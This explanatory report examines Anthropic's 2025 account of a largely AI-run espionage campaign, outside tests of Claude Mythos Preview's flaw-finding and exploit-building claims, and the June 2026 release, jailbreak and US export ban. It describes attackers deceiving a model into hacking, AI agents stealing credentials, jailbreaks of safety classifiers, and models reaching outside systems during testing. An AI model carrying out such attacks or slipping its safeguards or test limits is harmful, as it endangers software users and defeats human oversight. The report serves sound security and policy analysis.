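On the day of the announcement, Democratic senator Chris Murphy warned about unregulated AI, Common Dreams reported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate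 open models out of existence. Meta published open models, so LeCun also had an interest in the outcome. In the report, Anthropic did not ask for limits on open models. Its requests to Congress in December concerned testing, information sharing, help for defenders, disclosure by the largest developers and controls on chip exports.

China responded the next day. In its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the specifics, called the charge one of many "groundless accusations", and said that China opposes hacking. China could be expected to deny the charge whether or not it was true. The Bloomberg reporter who asked about the campaign had wrongly described it as "against" Anthropic.

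The same mistake appeared in Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. The committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) has "partially autonomous" in its headline, but its text describes "an autonomous attack against the U.S. company". Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director on December 2 to ask how the government was tracking and responding to such attacks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Hassan and Ernst (2025) repeated the "first documented case" claim and attributed it to Anthropic, but left out the company's "we believe".

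Graham testified in Amodei's place on December 17. The House Homeland Security Committee's transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), shows members treating the report as established fact. None asked Graham to defend the 80–90% figure or the case against China. Andy Ogles, the Republican chairing the session, called the campaign "an intentional attack to undermine the United States of America". Graham's written statement described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Anthropic had not publicly identified any American victim, though some of the companies may well have been American.

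Magaziner asked why Anthropic needed two weeks to notice the attack. Graham answered that the hackers had hidden where they were connecting from, made each task look harmless and deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Magaziner thought a request to find weaknesses in a system should be flagged immediately, but honest security staff make the same request every day.

Members mostly connected the report to causes they already supported. Magaziner and another Democrat, Shri Thanedar, used it to attack President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. Thanedar also wanted to renew a 2015 law, due to expire in January, that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. Graham asked Congress to give a permanent legal basis to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, and to create better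 channels for labs to share threat information. Ogles proposed a working group.

There is little sign that the report itself changed policy. In written answers after the hearing, Graham was still asking Congress to authorise CAISI and set up the channels. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic later briefed House members in private, but by then they were asking about its newer model, Mythos, and Ogles was planning a hearing on it. In September 2026, senators were still working on federal AI safety legislation. Reuters reporter Courtney Rozen linked the new calls for regulation to incidents in which AI models had reached outside systems during testing, not to the Chinese campaign.

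### Later evidence

The official letters cite Anthropic as their source, so they do not corroborate its report. Google offered some independent support for the wider trend. Its security engineering chief, Royal Hansen, testified at the same hearing that state-backed hackers had mostly used AI for research and troubleshooting until recently. Over the past year, he said, Google had found malware in real operations that used a language model to write malicious code or disguise itself. Hansen called this development "nascent" and did not say that Google had seen any sign of GTG-1002.

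In June 2026, Anthropic supplied one of the things critics had said was missing. Guru, Moix and Klein matched real misuse of Claude to the ATT&CK catalogue in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), and Verizon included some of the results in its annual report on data breaches. The study covered 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year. About two-thirds of the account holders had used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many of them let the model run an attack.

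Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, bears more directly on the 2025 forecast that less experienced groups would soon be able to carry out such attacks. The company wrote that the Chinese group's way of working had spread to "every class of actors we investigated", including lone criminals. In one case, a criminal linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations' systems in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work, though people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and warned that they were not typical, so they show that such attacks happen but not how common they are.

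These cases make the 2025 account more plausible, but they can't confirm who GTG-1002 worked for or how much of that campaign Claude carried out. Anthropic now called it a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign. Distrust also persisted. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified".

Parts of the September report were easier to verify than the 2025 report. Anthropic named the malware that a Russian espionage group had used, included a section of indicators, and said its attribution agreed with public reporting on a known group, Midnight Blizzard. In July, Microsoft had published its own analysis of one of the methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices.

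## Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026: the announcement and the tests of its claims

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and that it would not offer the model to the public. A claim about software flaws is easier to check than a claim about espionage, because the people who maintain the software can run the faulty code themselves. Maintainers, the British government's AI testers and independent researchers have since checked parts of Anthropic's claim.

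### Three publications and a restricted release

Anthropic published a system card of about 245 pages, a technical post on its hacking experiments, and the launch post for a programme called Project Glasswing. It was the company's first system card for a model it was not putting on general sale. In the card, Anthropic said it made that decision largely because of the model's hacking skills, which could help attackers as well as defenders.

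Anthropic added in a footnote that its safety framework had not required it to withhold the model. Under that framework, it had judged that the risk of catastrophe from weapons or from the model's own misbehaviour was low. So the most prominent decision to withhold a model since GPT-2 was not based on any published threshold that outsiders could check it against.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic restricted access to the model to selected organisations. According to the launch post, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, as would more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected other developers to reach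 the same abilities soon and wanted the most important software repaired before then. It also hoped to release models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

### How Anthropic arrived at "thousands"

Anthropic stated its central claim in two ways in the launch post. It first reported thousands of high-severity flaws, including "some" in each major operating system and browser. Further down, it dropped "some" and reported "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", many of them critical, in all the major operating systems and browsers. A reader could take the second version to mean thousands in each.

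The number was an estimate, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues explain in the technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). Hired security experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model had, and 98% a rating within one level. The researchers reasoned that if the ratings in the remaining reports were as accurate, there would be more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. They also wrote that they were "unable to state with certainty" that the unreviewed flaws were that serious, a caveat that Anthropic left out of the launch post.

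The estimate could be wrong because Anthropic first sent its reviewers the reports that looked most severe, so the 198 may not have been typical. Agreement about severity also doesn't measure the false-positive rate, the share of reports describing a flaw that doesn't exist. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told The Observer that Anthropic had published no such rate and no comparison with existing automated tools, according to the institute. She also objected that withholding the model prevented independent experts from testing the claims.

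Anthropic had a partial answer to the first point. Most of the flaws described in its technical post were memory errors, which a standard tool can confirm automatically. The researchers had not yet found a false positive in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, when using this check. The check doesn't work for mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets in unauthorized users, and it can't distinguish a trivial memory error from a serious one.

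flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complains that the system card contains no count of zero-days at all, and that its only "thousands" refers to transcripts that Anthropic reviewed for another purpose. That is a fair complaint about the document meant to explain why Anthropic withheld the model. But the company had published the count and its basis elsewhere on the same day, and the card refers readers to the technical post.

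The researchers explained only three previously unknown flaws in full, because maintainers had finished patching fewer than 1% of the total. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. A computer sending data to another keeps a list of the gaps that the receiver has not yet acknowledged. OpenBSD did not check where an acknowledged stretch of data began. An attacker could therefore send a starting point so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and the computer would treat it as lying both before the gap and after the last acknowledged data. The computer would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crash.

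The second flaw, in FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and the researchers doubted that anyone could easily turn it into a working attack. The third was far more serious because it let a stranger on the internet take complete control of a computer that ran the FreeBSD operating system and a common file-sharing service. These examples show that the model could find old flaws that experts had missed, but they are weak evidence of how serious thousands of others are. Anthropic's researchers wrote that the flaws they could discuss were among the simplest.

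The researchers published hashes for 15 other reports and exploits. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the code or produce a different file with the same code. When Anthropic publishes one of the files, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had that file in April. Until then, the hash is no evidence of what the file contains, and the researchers conceded that the files "could be empty".

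### Finding flaws

To search for vulnerabilities, the researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. They then ran many copies of the model, starting with the most promising files, and told each to find a vulnerability. A final copy judged whether each report was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw.

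Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on May 22, gave better evidence on the quality of the model's reports. By then Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

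The false-positive rate that Khlaaf had asked for was about 9% among the reports the model had rated serious. More than a third of those reports described something less serious or nothing at all, much more than one would expect from the 89% agreement in April. Anthropic used the new rates to project that the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software (6,202 × 0.624). "Thousands" was still a reasonable estimate, but people had confirmed only about 1,100 of those flaws.

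Anthropic also reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in their own software, a total that outsiders can't check. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*, left out the severity and so understated the claim, since the model had flagged twice that many possible flaws of any severity in open-source code alone.

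Maintainers rated flaws as less severe than the model did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck in September, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Among the flaws that both had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers may prefer to play down flaws in their own code, but reviewers hired by Anthropic had already rated flaws lower than the model did.

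Garrity also doubted Anthropic's updated claim that 91.4% of the findings were real, because the ledger listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). That comparison is a poor test of the claim, since fixes take a long time and most of the reported flaws had not yet been fixed. The withdrawals were 9% of the 2,736 findings in the ledger, which is about the 8.6% that would be false if Anthropic's claim were correct.

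Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published the most striking result from a maintainer. Its *The zero-days are numbered* credits an early version of Mythos Preview with finding 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had led to 22 such fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, according to PPC Land. Its engineers had reason to be sceptical of AI-written bug reports. They recalled in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that such reports to open-source projects were mostly known as "unwanted slop" only months earlier.

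The increase from 22 to 271 reflects more than the model's ability. Mozilla used software that runs each suspected bug and discards the ones it can't reproduce, which removes many false alarms whichever model produced them. A longer or broader search would also have raised the count. The model's advantage was doing a great deal of expert work quickly. Mozilla said it hadn't seen any bug that "couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher", as quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

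The maintainers of curl, a widely used code library for transferring data, got much less from Mythos Preview. They had already checked their code with several AI tools. Garrity recounts that three of the model's five findings were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a genuine vulnerability that the maintainers considered low-severity. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, saw "no evidence" that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools. But the code may have had too few flaws left for any tool to stand out.

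Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made the most careful attempt to combine this evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It counted publicly recorded flaws rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch did not treat this as proof of a better model, because the increase coincided with a surge in spending on such searches, including Anthropic's credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it among thousands of files.

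Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were too. It thought the new model probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. The ratings Garrity later collected are evidence against the claim about better judgment.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier goes further and says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He blames news outlets that "uncritically parroted" the company. His claim about the models is too strong. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported a test in which each model got one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, more than twice as many as Opus 4.6, and took full control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did.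 But the results depend on exploit building as well as flaw finding, and the models may have had different budgets despite getting the same number of runs. Schneier's objection to Anthropic's "trust us" is easier to defend. The company had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but it could still have run a conventional tool on the same code and published how many flaws it found.

### Building exploits

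The evidence is much stronger that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, without which a flaw is of little use to an attacker. In one of the April experiments, Carlini and colleagues gave the model flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 had turned such flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines the damage from a successful attack, so these were not attacks on a complete browser. The researchers also reported attacks that did escape the sandbox, but withheld the details because nobody had fixed the flaws yet.

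They also reported that the model found flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, that an attacker could trigger from another machine. After several thousand scans, it had failed to exploit any of them remotely, because Linux has several layers of defence. It succeeded only where the attacker already had an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen of these cases, it combined two to four flaws to gain full control.

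The researchers wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a system and had a working exploit by morning. If that is typical, it matters more than any benchmark, because it would mean an attacker no longer needs expertise. But the researchers did not report how many engineers tried this or how often the model failed.

In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results from two new academic benchmarks and an updated Anthropic benchmark.

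| Benchmark | Task | Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Run code of the attacker's choice in Chrome's V8 engine, using 41 known flaws | Succeeded on 21 | None succeeded with the same tools; one succeeded on 2 with its own special software |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 known flaws, with two hours for each and some standard defences switched off | Succeeded on 157 | Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 |
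| SCONE-bench | Find and exploit flaws in 12 smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency) in a simulation | $35 million, from all 12 | About $20 million for the next best |

The first two tests give the model the flaw, so they measure building exploits separately from finding flaws. Anthropic ran its own models in all three tests. For ExploitBench, a computer program scored the attempts, and the benchmark's creators checked Anthropic's transcripts. The model's 157 successes on ExploitGym amount to 17% of the flaws in the test. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws are exploitable, which would put the model's success rate on exploitable flaws at about 27%.

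Because the flaws were public, the model could have seen solutions to some of them in its training data. One case suggests that it didn't rely only on memory. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create ExploitBench, had privately discussed a technique for exploiting one of the flaws more reliably but dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview used that technique, and Lee knew of no public description of it.

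Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Many of the scores come from developers, so the index is not a fully independent check, but the gap is large and appears in tests by several groups.

These results are evidence against Newport's suggestion, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, that the model might be better understood as Opus 4.6 "tuned to perform better on a handful of benchmarks". Anthropic had supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but both came out after the April launch, so tuning a model for them in advance would have been hard. Such tuning also would not explain Mozilla's results. Newport also wanted readers to discount almost entirely what AI companies claim about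 their own models, which was defensible in April, before outsiders had done much testing.

### Attacking a whole network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to the model and tested whether it could carry out an attack from start to finish. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute's report, begins with puzzles in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

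The testers then ran the model on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and the testers estimate that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it finished 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck on the part involving ordinary office computers, so the failure shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

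The simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also given it network access, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. The tests could also have understated the model's ability, because its results were still improving when it reached the computing limit.

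Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", but the institute had not tested it on one. Most errors in coverage of dangerous capabilities make a model sound more alarming, but this one reassured readers about a question the tests had left open.

In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The increase from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance with so few attempts, so the first success on Cooling Tower is the clearer sign of improvement. The Decoder reported in its headline that the model had cleared all the institute's attack simulations. The model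 had completed each of the two simulations at least once, but it failed seven of its ten attempts at Cooling Tower.

The institute's shorter tests had become too easy to measure the full extent of Mythos Preview's hacking ability. In February, the institute had estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview beat that trend and solved the six longest tasks every time, even with a tight limit on computing.

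The two versions confused the press. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a story for the Pakistani broadcaster ARY News, Shah (2026) wrote that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities". Epoch reported that the institute had first tested an early internal version and that Glasswing partners had been using the stronger one since April 7, so the model's users had gained nothing new in May.

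The same confusion made Anthropic's caution look stranger than it was. On April 30, the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that the institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that anyone could already use it. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the early version of Mythos. But on Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead of the trend, well behind the version of Mythos that Anthropic was withholding.

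Sceptics also noted that the launch of GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming readings of the April announcement. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened if Mythos Preview, which was better at building exploits, had gone on sale without safeguards.

### The June release

On June 9, Anthropic released a successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Anthropic said that both are the same underlying model and that Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. It also described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

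The safeguards had changed. Classifiers now flagged requests about hacking, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. The system passed these requests from Fable 5 to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes for harmless questions. It also began keeping all traffic for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests.

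The classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks in a test where no one tried to evade them. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner sent single harmful requests using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. But UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic disclosed this and wrote that it is "likely impossible" to prevent such jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch people before they used one on a large scale.

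On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for models like Mythos Preview. It released Fable 5 to the public eighteen days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) emphasised how fast the company had moved from that position to a public release, but put the interval at less than three months.

The release is consistent with the April warning, because Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to release such models once it had the safeguards, which it planned to test first on a less capable Opus model. But Anthropic set that condition and decided itself that it had met it, and it never said beforehand what result would count as "strong enough". An outsider can't tell whether the safeguards improved a great deal in eighteen days or the company became more willing to accept the remaining risk.

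The short interval also left maintainers little time. By May 22, they had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anyone who found a working jailbreak in June could have used the model to build powerful exploits for software that was still unpatched. The April plan to protect the most important software first was therefore far from complete when the public release began, and its success depended heavily on the classifiers.

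Bloomberg's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), misdescribed the safeguards, although the article's first sentence correctly said that Anthropic would block the model from cyber tasks. The difference matters because a jailbreak can get past a block but can't add an ability the model lacks. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* correctly reported that Fable kept the abilities of Mythos behind layers of safeguards.

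*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article, said in a photo caption that Anthropic had "initially deemed the model too dangerous to release". In the launch post, Anthropic had written only that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview "generally available", and it had given the model to about 50 organisations. But the caption is closer to Anthropic's position than the same phrase was to OpenAI's position on GPT-2. OpenAI had said it was unsure, whereas Anthropic wrote in May that it had not released such models because people could misuse them to cause severe harm.

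In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

### The claims one by one

| Anthropic's claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model found serious, previously unknown flaws in important software | Confirmed | Maintainers patched flaws in OpenBSD and Linux, and Mozilla rated 180 of the Firefox flaws as high severity |
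| It found thousands of high or critical flaws | Partly confirmed | Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 in open-source software by May 22; the rest is projection or partners' own counts, and maintainers often gave lower ratings |
| It found flaws in every major operating system and browser | Partly confirmed | Anthropic described flaws in Linux, and Mozilla confirmed those in Firefox; for most of the others, the April post has only general descriptions and hashes |
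| It was a leap in building exploits | Confirmed | It was far ahead of other models on new benchmarks, and about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's index |
| It was a leap in finding flaws | Partly confirmed | Mozilla found many more flaws and curl found almost none; Anthropic's own comparison with older models matched the number of runs but not necessarily the cost |
| People without security training can use it to get working exploits | Not checkable | Anthropic reported successes by its own engineers, but no number of attempts or failures |
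| Other developers would soon have similar abilities | Confirmed | GPT-5.5 matched the early version within weeks, and OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench by September |
| Without safeguards, wide access to such abilities could cause severe harm | Not checkable | Anthropic did not release the model that way, and UK AISI's simulated networks had no defenders |

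## Washington's response to Mythos: from briefings to an export ban

President Trump revoked the previous administration's main order on AI safety in January 2025, during his first week back in office. Seventeen months later, his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline. Officials first became concerned because of what Anthropic told them about Mythos Preview. By June they also had a report from Amazon and a hurried check by the National Security Agency (NSA).

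### Private briefings in April

Senior officials heard about the model before the public did. *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and other executives a week before the April 7 announcement. Vance had championed deregulation but grew more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*.

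On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of major banks to the Treasury and warned them about attacks using Mythos or similar models. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) pointed out that none of Anthropic's published examples specifically concerned a bank. The closest was a browser attack that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thought the meeting "undoubtedly" reflected Anthropic's talks with the government. If so, the bankers heard the lab's claims from two of the country's most powerful financial officials. The meeting was still sensible, because warning banks does little harm if the lab has exaggerated.

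Three days later, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented holding it back as its own decision, but Hassett made it sound as if the government could veto the release, a power no law gave it.

The White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120 organisations. Officials cited security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported. The security concern had some basis, since unauthorised users had reportedly reached Mythos through an outside vendor. But Dean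 Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, summed up federal policy as "Just 'cause we said so" in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, and found no formal process or particular legal authority behind the refusal.

### The drug-approval comparison and the June order

The White House had other reasons besides Mythos to discuss tests for AI. A plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by government was under way before the model appeared, one source told Axios (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). In early May, officials were considering a wider order on new models. Some wanted the government to get first access but no power to block a release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

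Hassett went further on May 6, saying the White House was studying a process in which AI models would be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Hassett was explicitly referring to models that create software vulnerabilities.

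By that evening, Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had retreated, saying the government was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". In *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*, Bailey (2026) thought the comparison with medicines was a stretch, because medicines are stable products, while an AI system's behaviour can shift between testing and use. Bailey also blamed the administration for its own surprise. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which made it harder for the company to keep the government informed. Meanwhile, CAISI, which already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, was adding agreements with Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft.

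Trump was due to sign a milder, voluntary order on May 21. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, spoke to him in the hours before the signing, and he postponed it. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), published by Axios, quotes a source who called the order "just something doomers wanted". Semafor reported that OpenAI supported it. Besides Anthropic's warnings, officials were therefore hearing from AI companies both for and against the order.

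Trump signed the order on June 2. Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that it was nearly identical to a draft that had leaked in May. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners got it, and the final version cut this to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump's order, told agencies to build a classified test of AI systems' hacking ability. The director of the NSA would use the test to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", and developers could then volunteer those models for early government access. The order stated that nothing in this part authorised mandatory licensing. Agencies had 60 days to set this up, so the process was unfinished when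 Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week after the order.

On June 5 the administration issued NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on AI and national security. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or change one without federal approval. This requirement seems to stem more from the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic than from any finding about hacking.

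In an essay on June 10, the day after the launch, Amodei called Mythos the "emblematic example" of AI's risks to national security and proposed mandatory testing by qualified third parties. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* puts the essay two days before the ban, but there is no sign that the essay influenced the decision.

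### Four days on the market

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and hosts its models, had found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models. At least five other companies called officials too, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

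eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reported that the White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's finding, and that the agency concluded the safeguards could be removed. The NSA had already been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties.

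Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, and some of its own staff were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Amodei called Lutnick to say the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

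The administration and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of what led to the export ban. Sacks gave the administration's account on X, as Fortune (2026) reported, and unnamed officials added to it in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic gave its account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and through people close to the company.

| Disputed point | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
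|---|---|---|
| Was the launch approved? | The company failed to "honor" the June 2 order | Officials had explicitly approved it |
| Did officials give a proper warning? | They spent hours early on Friday asking the company to withdraw the model | They called at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei would neither fix the jailbreak nor withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
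| What did the jailbreak expose? | Abilities that threaten national security | A few minor, already known flaws that other models can find |

Nobody has published records that would settle the first three points. The complaint about the June 2 order appears weak, because the scheme was voluntary and agencies had not finished designing it.

### The "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department usually controls exports through published rules, but it can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used such letters to stop American firms from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. US rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as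 an export, so the letter to Anthropic covered the company's own foreign employees in California.

Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

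The law firm Mayer Brown found both uses novel. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but no copy of the model. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. Mayer Brown accepted that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but it knew of no precedent for using that ground against every foreigner. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". An American customer with employees in Canada sued.

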